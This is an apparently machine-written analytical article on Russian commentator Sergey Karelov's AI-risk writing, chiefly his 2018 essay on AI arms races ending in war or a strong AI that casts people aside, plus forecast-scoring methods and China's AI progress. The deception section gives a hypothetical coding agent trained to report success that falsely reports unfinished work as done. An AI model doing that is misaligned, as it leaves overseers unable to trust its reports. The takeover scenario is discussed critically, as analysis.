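# Sergey Karelov's commentary and forecasts on AI risk

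## Who Sergey Karelov is and how the forecasts are scored

Sergey Karelov (Сергей Карелов) is a Russian technology analyst who writes about artificial intelligence on his Telegram channel, *Малоизвестное интересное* (roughly "little-known and interesting"), and in essays on Medium. His subjects include the risks of AI, whether it is a non-human intelligence, how soon it will match people, and China's progress in building it.

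Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and the differences matter a good deal when someone forecasts the year AGI will arrive. AI deception means an AI system causing people to believe something false in a way that serves its task or goal. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

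### Career

The Sergey Karelov described in the business press comes from the computer industry. Zonebourse's *Sergey Karelov*, a career record on a French-language market-data site, lists senior posts at IBM and at Silicon Graphics, a maker of high-performance computers. According to the same record, Karelov founded the Moscow company Witology with Alexander Oslon on 7 April 2010 and ran its technical side.

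Witology sold crowdsourcing methods for getting large groups of people to solve problems together. It ran its first pilot, for the Russian Ministry of Education, on Spigit, an American platform that it bought as a service. Spigit had too little capacity, so Witology commissioned its own platform from the software firm Auriga. According to EWDN's undated news item *Russian oligarch invests in Russian crowdsourcing platform*, the billionaire Mikhail Prokhorov's ONEXIM Group and Sputnik Group agreed to invest a total of $5 million, with ONEXIM getting 41% of the company and Sputnik 8.94%. Karelov and Oslon kept a 50.06% majority.

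Neither source mentions the channel or the Medium essays. Witology's founder is probably the channel's author, but the only evidence is a shared name and line of work. There are no reliable starting dates for the channel or the essays, and no dated figure for their readership.

If the two are the same person, Karelov has long experience selling and building computer systems and an interest in how groups reason, but his career shows no work in machine-learning research. This matters less for assessing his track record, since forecasts can be checked against events regardless of who made them.

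### AI on Russian Telegram

Hi-News.ru's *Подборка Telegram-каналов на которые нужно подписаться в 2026 году* (2026), a list of recommended channels from a Russian technology site, puts the number of Telegram channels at more than 1.5 million as of October 2024. Karelov's channel is not among the list's ten picks. Only one pick, Neural Shit, is devoted to AI. It collects trends, memes and oddities, and is recommended for sparing readers boring articles. Another pick covers inventions and start-ups more broadly. The list reflects one writer's taste and doesn't measure what Russians read, but it gives an idea of the light, newsy style in which a general reader may meet the subject.

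DFRLab's *What Russia reads on Telegram* (2022) used the analysis tool TGStat to identify the ten political channels with the most subscribers, and found that nine were pro-Kremlin and spread pro-war propaganda and disinformation. That finding is four years old and concerns politics, so it can't show how Russian channels cover AI.

In October 2022 the Kremlin was not blocking Telegram, and Russians could read it without a VPN, a tool that routes traffic around national blocks. By August 2026 Hi-News.ru's *Что читать в MAX* (2026) was recommending channels on the rival messenger MAX and mentioning that far from everyone had access to Telegram channels. It gives no number, so any estimate of the share of Karelov's readers inside Russia who lost access would be a guess. Any undated subscriber count for his channel is also hard to use, because people who can no longer open Telegram may stay subscribed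 for years.

Views are the better guide for that reason. DFRLab used engagement rate by reach, which is the average number of views per post divided by the number of subscribers. A hypothetical channel with 100,000 subscribers and an average of 20,000 views per post has a rate of 20%. If access gets harder and views halve, the rate drops to 10% even if the subscriber count stays the same.

### Whose forecast is it?

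People who comment on research often relay predictions that aren't their own, and it would be unfair to blame them for the bad ones or credit them with the good ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the head of a laboratory expects AGI by 2028. If Karelov only reports this, it is a relayed claim and is left out of the record. If Karelov adds that the laboratory head is right, or builds a further argument on the date as though it were settled, it counts as an endorsed forecast and is tallied separately from Karelov's own. If Karelov answers that 2026 is more realistic, that is Karelov's own forecast.

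Some cases will be borderline, because commentators often repeat a striking prediction with obvious relish but without giving an opinion on it. A workable test is whether a reader could fairly tell Karelov "you were wrong" if the prediction failed, which they couldn't if he had only repeated it with relish.

When a Telegram post condenses an essay, the two count as one forecast, because counting them separately would double the reward for a lucky guess. The essay determines what the post meant, since it has room for definitions and hedges that a post of a few paragraphs may leave out. When a later text answers the same question differently, it counts as a shift, whether or not Karelov announced it, and both answers stay on the record under their own dates.

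### Four verdicts

A scorable forecast is a dated statement about the future with a deadline and an outcome that can be checked. It is marked "came true", "failed" or "not yet due". Any other statement is marked "cannot be scored".

An invented forecast such as "AI will change everything soon" cannot be scored, because "soon" sets no deadline and no event would count as everything failing to change. "An AI will win contest X by the end of 2026", also invented, can be scored because the contest publishes its winner and the forecast has a fixed deadline. On 5 December 2026, the verdict would be "not yet due" unless an AI had already won.

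Real statements tend to fall somewhere between those two. In EWDN's report on Witology, ONEXIM's chief executive, Dmitry Razumov, expects the project's value to increase significantly over the next few years. A company's value can be checked, but he doesn't specify how large the increase would be or how many years it would take. Anyone scoring the statement would have to supply both numbers, and would then be scoring their own forecast rather than his. Karelov's remark in the same report, that crowdsourcing offers solutions to problems once thought unsolvable, isn't a forecast because it describes what the method can already do.

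Forecasts about AGI have the same problem to a greater degree. Each has to be judged by the definition its author gave. If the author gave none, a verdict is fair only if all the common definitions lead to the same answer.

Deadlines can also distort the hit rate, because a forecast that something will happen *by* a date can come true early but can't fail until the date arrives. If three of ten forecasts for the end of 2030 have already come true, counting only the settled ones gives three out of three, even if the other seven later fail. So an early success is marked correct at once but should enter the hit rate only when its deadline passes, together with the failures due on the same day.

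A hit rate also doesn't measure how difficult the forecasts were. Someone who predicts every January that a large company will release a new model will be right every time without showing any particular foresight. It is more useful to compare a forecast with what other informed people expected when it was made.

### When there is a probability

Some forecasters attach a probability to a prediction, which allows a finer measure, the Brier score. For a single forecast, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

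The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose the true chance of an event is q. The expected score for saying p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the best policy is to state the probability one believes. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% receives an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 100% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

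A Brier score requires a numerical probability, and a word like "likely" may mean 55% to one writer and 90% to another. Karelov's forecasts without a number therefore get a verdict but no Brier score.

### What can distort the record

The sources on Karelov's career and on Telegram contain no dated forecast by Karelov about AI, so his record has to come from his posts and essays, and it depends heavily on which of them a reader sees. Suppose a forecaster has made 100 scorable forecasts and 40 were right. If admirers repost each success three times as often as each failure, someone who reads only the reposts sees 120 successes and 60 failures, a hit rate of 67%. If critics do the reverse, the reader sees 40 successes and 180 failures, or 18%. Only a continuous run of posts between two dates, including the dull ones, would give a figure near the true 40%.

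A Telegram channel's author can edit or delete old posts, so a copy that someone else made at the time is better evidence than the current channel.

Translation can also make a wrong forecast look correct. In Russian, *ИИ победит* means that AI will win, while *ИИ сможет победить* means only that it will be able to. If AI never enters the contest, the first forecast is wrong but the second remains open, so each forecast has to be scored on the original Russian verb.

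## Karelov's case that AI is a non-human intelligence that can deceive

There is no reliably dated definition of "non-human intelligence" by Karelov, and no dated post by him on deception by AI. He did write a long essay in 2018 on how competition over AI could end in disaster. In one of its two endings, a machine decides that it has no use for people.

The essay is a chapter of Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018), *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта*, a working paper on the international and social consequences of AI. It was published by the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank that advises ministries and other bodies involved in foreign policy. The English version, RIAC's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, replaces the author's name with the job titles of founder and chief technology officer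 of Witology and chairman of a league of independent experts. Karelov has the same titles in the working paper. The writer also calls the AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee a former colleague at Silicon Graphics, which fits Karelov's career record. So Witology's founder wrote at length about AI, which makes it more likely that he also writes the channel.

### The 2018 argument

Karelov writes that until 2018, public discussion of AI's dangers covered lost jobs, the legal problems of driverless cars, cybersecurity and a possible "revolt of the machines". These fears faded into the background when politicians and soldiers turned their attention elsewhere. He uses "AI nationalism", a term from an essay by Ian Hogarth, to mean putting a country's own economic and military interests ahead of international cooperation, and "AI nationalization" to mean pooling state and private companies' resources for the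 same purpose.

From there the argument runs in five steps:

1. Governments expect AI to give the leading country economic and military superiority.
2. They can't easily keep the technology at home, so they turn to restrictions on exports, investment, publication and the movement of talent.
3. Fear of falling behind makes them draw private companies and scientists into military work, as China already does.
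4. The resulting arms race sustains itself, even if AI progresses more slowly than expected.
5. The race ends in a great war, or in a "strong" AI that removes both sides.

Karelov gives three reasons for the expectations in step 1. AI can raise efficiency in almost every industry, much as electricity did. Judging by military history, it could also produce new classes of weapons, as happened with stealth technology, and change how armies fight. Finally, some officers believe that it could break the nuclear stalemate in favour of whoever acts first. He concedes that all this is largely hypothetical and rests on extrapolating the current pace of progress. This does little to weaken his argument, because governments act on what they expect, and a mistaken belief in a decisive weapon can start a race as easily as a correct one.

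The second step rests on what he calls technological entanglement. American companies drive American AI, but they put research laboratories in China and hire thousands of Chinese specialists. Chinese investors own significant stakes in promising Silicon Valley companies, and Chinese students study at the best American universities. A government that wanted to keep AI to itself would have to cut all these ties, and Karelov expects governments to try.

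Karelov's evidence that the trends are general is weaker than he suggests. He read more than 20 national AI plans published by the end of August 2018 and found both trends clearly present in all of them. Yet he lists only five countries that had announced some form of AI nationalism: China, the United States, India, the United Kingdom and France. Japan's strategy, which he describes as a 25-page plan for AI services with productivity, health and mobility as its priorities, is hard to read as preparation for an arms race.

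### War or the forester

Step 5 is the most alarming, and Karelov defends it least. After the first ending, the next war "will be fought with sticks and stones". He calls the second the "AI singularity", or in Russian "the coming of the forester", after an old joke. In the usual telling, partisans and Germans fight over a wood for days until the forester throws them all out. Karelov's strong AI also throws out the rival powers, because it doesn't need them.

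The Russian and English versions differ on how likely each ending is. In Russian, Karelov calls the war "far more likely" (*куда более вероятным*) and says only that the forester is "not ruled out". In English, he calls the war "the most probable" and the strong AI "a possibility", so an English reader would take him to be more worried about runaway machines than he was. He gives no deadline for either ending, so the prediction cannot be scored.

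The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in neither of the two ways Karelov allows. His best answer is his point about the nuclear stalemate. Deterrence works because each side expects enough of the other's weapons to survive a first strike and hit back. If AI allowed one side to find and destroy those weapons in time, striking first would become advantageous, and each side would have a reason to strike before the other could. (The English version translates the Russian word for "deterrence" as "containment", which hides the point.) But Karelov says that nobody has proved AI can do this, so the catastrophe he considers more probable depends on a capability that he treats as an open question.

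The forester scenario needs even more support. The arms race would have to produce a strong AI, the AI would have to judge people useless for some purpose, and it would need the power to act on that judgement. Karelov gives a reason only for the first step, that an arms race speeds up research.

The working paper is calmer in its introduction, according to which popular culture has made AI look like a Pandora's box that leads to the apocalypse. This alarm seems groundless, the introduction argues, but the danger of an AI arms race is real. That view is compatible with the ending Karelov considers more likely, but not with the forester ending.

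### The harms short of catastrophe

Most of the essay concerns damage that would come well before either ending. Karelov thinks AI may halt globalization and replace it with "global Balkanization". In his view, countries that lag behind the two leaders, including France, Germany, India and South Korea, would become AI colonies. They would hand over their data, the new gold and silver, and hope for financial help in return.

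He also expects democracies to start treating their technology companies as China does. His main example is Project Maven, an American military programme that used deep learning to classify images from drones. About 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees signed a petition against building "warfare technology", and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract. Within days, Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security argued that the ethical choice for Google's engineers was to take on some national-security projects. Sandro Gaycken, an adviser to NATO, said that the CIA should force Silicon Valley's "naive hippy developers" to understand.

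Karelov extends this logic to the point where AI scientists work wherever the military sends them, which he compares to the *sharashki*, the research laboratories in Stalin's prison camps. He thinks America too would accept this if the danger looked serious enough: "Any democracy ends where a high level of danger for national security begins." This is too strong as a general law, since Britain and the United States both fought the Second World War and remained democracies. It is much easier to believe the narrower claim that fear of a rival weakens a company's ability to refuse military work.

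In 2018, Karelov feared what governments would do with AI more than he feared humans losing control of it. The governments in his account use AI exactly as they intend to, so "misuse" would be an odd name for his main worry. His account doesn't mention damage to human thinking.

Karelov proposes no remedy either. He mentions a pledge by Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and others not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and a petition in which 116 specialists asked the United Nations to ban them. He then notes that the UN has not responded and cites Gaycken, who thought such initiatives risked giving authoritarian states an advantage. Karelov reports both positions without saying who is right. But his fourth step limits the possible remedies, because if the race no longer depends on how fast AI advances, slowing research wouldn't be enough to stop it. The rivals would have to change what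 they expect of each other.

### What a non-human mind would need

The forester is the closest thing in the essay to a non-human intelligence. The working paper has two definitions of strong AI that help clarify what such a machine would have to be like. The introduction defines it as AI that can make conscious management decisions on its own. In a separate chapter, Dmitry Sheftelovich, a specialist in autonomous systems, requires only that it can do at least what an adult can, such as draw conclusions and plan actions.

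Sheftelovich's definition is enough for Karelov's argument. A machine that plans well and pursues a goal that people do nothing to advance could push them aside without feeling anything. But the machine would need such a goal, and Karelov doesn't explain where it would come from.

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes a large space of possible intelligences in which all animals, including humans, occupy a single point or a small cloud. Natural selection put them there and gave them a drive to preserve themselves in a dangerous physical world. A very different kind of optimization produces AI.

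This supports the idea of a non-human mind better than it supports the comparison with the forester. If AI has a different origin, we can't assume that it shares human sympathies, or the human appetite for survival and territory. The forester in the joke has that appetite, since he clears the wood because he regards it as his. To conclude that a different mind is dangerous, we need a further reason to expect it to have dangerous aims. One possible reason is that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any aim, so a system could seek them without any inborn drive. That would repair Karelov's argument, but he doesn't make the point in 2018.

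The media scholar Iosif Dzyaloshinsky (2022) also sees a fundamental difference between human and artificial intelligence, though he presents it as a hypothesis. He traces human intelligence to many thousands of years of history, including the development of the human personality. This difference, too, is one of origin, and it does not directly show whether AI is dangerous.

Both views conflict with the idea that AI merely imitates people. If it did, it would have roughly the same faults as the people it copied, and their behavior would be a fairly good guide to its own. But the fluent language of a non-human mind could mislead people, because a sentence that signals remorse or agreement in a person might have quite different causes in a machine.

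### Can a machine without intentions deceive?

An AI can deceive, in the sense of causing a false belief that serves a task or goal, without being conscious. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever it reports success, and the agent learns to report success on work it hasn't finished. The false report serves the goal the agent was trained for. If the same agent gets a composer's birth year wrong, and nothing depends on the answer, that is a hallucination, which is an ordinary error.

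The philosopher Karpenko (2026) disputes the sceptical reply that the agent has no goals, only behaviour that people describe as if it had them. *Функциональная агентность искусственного интеллекта* distinguishes ontological, functional and ascribed agency, and argues that functional agency is genuine, not metaphorical. The argument draws on the teleological theory of function, which explains what a thing is for by how it came to be there. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. By the same reasoning, a false report could be "for" winning approval if training preserved the habit because it won approval. That would be enough to speak of deception without assuming the machine has an inner life, though it wouldn't show that the machine resents or plots anything.

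In 2018 Karelov and colleagues were interested in how AI can be deceived, rather than how it can deceive people. Sheftelovich describes how an innocuous-looking pair of glasses can fool a face-recognition system, and how a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a monkey. These failures of perception aren't evidence about whether a system can mislead its users. They do suggest one way machine intelligence differs from ours, since it can misidentify a picture that a child would easily recognize.

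### The case for calm

Alexander Kugaevskikh, who heads a master's programme in AI systems at ITMO University, repeatedly told Russian readers in autumn 2026 not to worry. He wasn't answering Karelov, and there is no dated reply from Karelov to him. On 30 September he told the broadcaster RT that AI might surpass people in future but that nobody could yet hand it full control of complex systems, as Sushkova (2026) reported in *Доцент ИТМО Кугаевских*. His reasons were that AI systems hallucinate and don't set goals, according to the headline of RuNews24.ru's *«Галлюцинируют и не ставят цели»* (2026). By 1 December he was calling leading developers' fears of losing control poorly founded, according to Skubey (2026) in *Эксперт Кугаевских*.

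Kugaevskikh's point about goals counts against the forester scenario, in which the AI must have an aim of its own, but not against the great war scenario, which Karelov thought far more likely and in which governments supply the goals. He also grants that AI can already form strategies and tackle a broad range of problems. A system that is good at strategy can still mislead people while pursuing a goal someone else gave it, as the coding agent does.

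People may not stay in charge even if AI is unreliable. Sheftelovich pointed out in 2018 that short-range air and missile defences already left humans out of the decision because human operators react too slowly, and that modern anti-ship missiles could divide targets among themselves. In those cases armed forces gave up control to gain speed, and the race Karelov describes would increase the pressure to do so. The fears that Kugaevskikh dismisses come from leading developers, who see their own systems before anyone else does. He may be right that it is too early to hand over full control of a complex system, but that is a weak reason for confidence that competing states and companies will hold back.

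Denis Tulinov, who writes the Telegram channel "Vagus nerve", argues in *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot*, an undated column for the site T-invariant, that it makes no sense to stop training ChatGPT and other models. "Stochastic parrot" is a sceptics' name for a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Karelov's 2018 essay doesn't call for a halt to training, so Tulinov's argument doesn't contradict it.

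### Has Karelov become more alarmed?

The next dated work after the 2018 essay is a Medium essay of 22 October 2021, *Почему нейронаука зашла в тупик* ("Why neuroscience has reached a dead end"), listed in the references of a 2023 course from ИНТУИТ, a Russian online-education site. It shows that Karelov was publishing on Medium by then, but its title is no evidence that he had become more or less alarmed about AI. There is thus no dated shift in his views since 2020 to report. When Karelov described the fading of the "revolt of the machines" in 2018, he was writing about the changing priorities of politicians and soldiers and didn't present it as a change in his own views.

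## Forecasts of AI timelines and of China's progress

There are no known dated forecasts by Karelov from 2020 or later about when AI will reach a given ability or whether China will catch up with the United States. It is therefore not possible to assess his accuracy on either question or whether his forecasts have changed. He may well have made such forecasts, since his channel covers AI and GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 have all been released since 2020.

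The 2018 essay set no deadlines, so none of its forecasts can be scored, but two of its expectations about China and its rivals can still be compared with what happened.

### Keeping AI at home

Karelov expected governments to try to keep AI to themselves by restricting exports, investment, publication and the movement of talent. The United States did restrict exports, and according to the German broadcaster DW, its controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment have preserved its lead in computing power.

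He deserves only moderate credit for this, because Hogarth had already coined the term "AI nationalism" and Karelov was extrapolating a trend he saw in published national plans.

Events have contradicted Karelov's view on publication. Chinese companies have released some of their best models with open weights, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. A country determined to hoard AI would be unlikely to allow this. Free models may win China influence abroad, which would reconcile the releases with Karelov's argument about national rivalry. But if rivalry can lead to openness as well as secrecy, his argument can't be used to predict which to expect.

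### Colonies without the data

Karelov also thought that countries behind the two leaders would become "AI colonies" that supplied them with data.

Russia looks like a candidate for borrowing foreign AI, because its domestic industry is weak. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Russia has profitable technology companies, such as the online marketplaces Avito, Wildberries and Ozon, but that war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened its technological gap with other countries. Shares in the social media company VK have lost more than 80% of their value in five years despite state support and little competition. But neither the industry's weakness nor VK's share price shows how many Russian products already run on Chinese models.

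Even if the number is large, the arrangement needn't resemble the one Karelov described, in which colonies give up their data. A Russian bank that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers without sending any customer data to China. It would still depend on the Chinese developer for the next version, which the developer might decide not to publish.

### Has China caught up?

TIME's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* makes two claims in its title. Whether China has "caught up" can be checked once someone chooses what to compare, but the claim that it "may now win the future" can't be proven false by any date.

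In its New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the year before Karelov's essay, China's government aimed to catch up with the United States by 2020 and achieve a scientific breakthrough by 2025, according to The Insider, an independent Russian news site. A government can set a goal without expecting to meet it, but treating these goals as forecasts shows how much the choice of measure matters. China missed the 2020 target in large language models, because OpenAI published GPT-3 that year and no Chinese laboratory had an equivalent. The 2025 target is harder to judge. DeepSeek-R1 could count as the breakthrough, although OpenAI had built a reasoning model first.

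R1 brought China's released models close to OpenAI's in quality. The Stanford research scholar Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, rated R1 on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek's V3 on a par with GPT-4o, both at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, roughly seven months behind GPT-4o, which came out in May. It released R1 in January 2025, roughly four months behind the preview of o1, which came out in September 2024.

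Investors had evidently not expected this. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 18%, cutting the company's value by $589 billion. The fall is useful for judging forecasters, though it doesn't measure who was ahead. Anyone who predicted in mid-2024 that a Chinese laboratory would match OpenAI's best released reasoning model within a year would have seen something the market missed, but the same prediction in February 2025 would have shown no foresight.

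Nearly two years later, American companies still have the best released models overall, but Chinese companies have the best open-weight models. A 2020 forecast that "China will lead in AI by the end of 2026" would therefore be on track to fail by the first measure and succeed by the second. Neither verdict would be fair unless the forecaster had said which measure they meant.

China is furthest behind in chips. DW reports that in DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910 reached 60% of the performance of Nvidia's older H100 at running trained models. At that rate, it would take about 167,000 Ascends to match 100,000 H100s, even if linking them together lost no performance. In practice, linking more chips is harder and costs more, and Huawei can't make as many chips as Nvidia does. The Ascends fall much further short at training new models.

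### How soon?

Karelov's 2018 essay gives no date for the arrival of strong AI. Predictions that mention a number of years can be just as hard to score. The Insider describes a set of essays whose author warns that AGI could be only two or three years away. Because of the word "could", the prediction would not be wrong even if AGI took ten years to arrive.

The same essays predict that without export controls on GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's computing, China will develop military applications for AI and use them to reshape the global order. The United States has such controls, so the prediction can't be proved wrong while they remain in place. Karelov had treated export restrictions as an early step towards an arms race, but these essays present them as a restraint on China.
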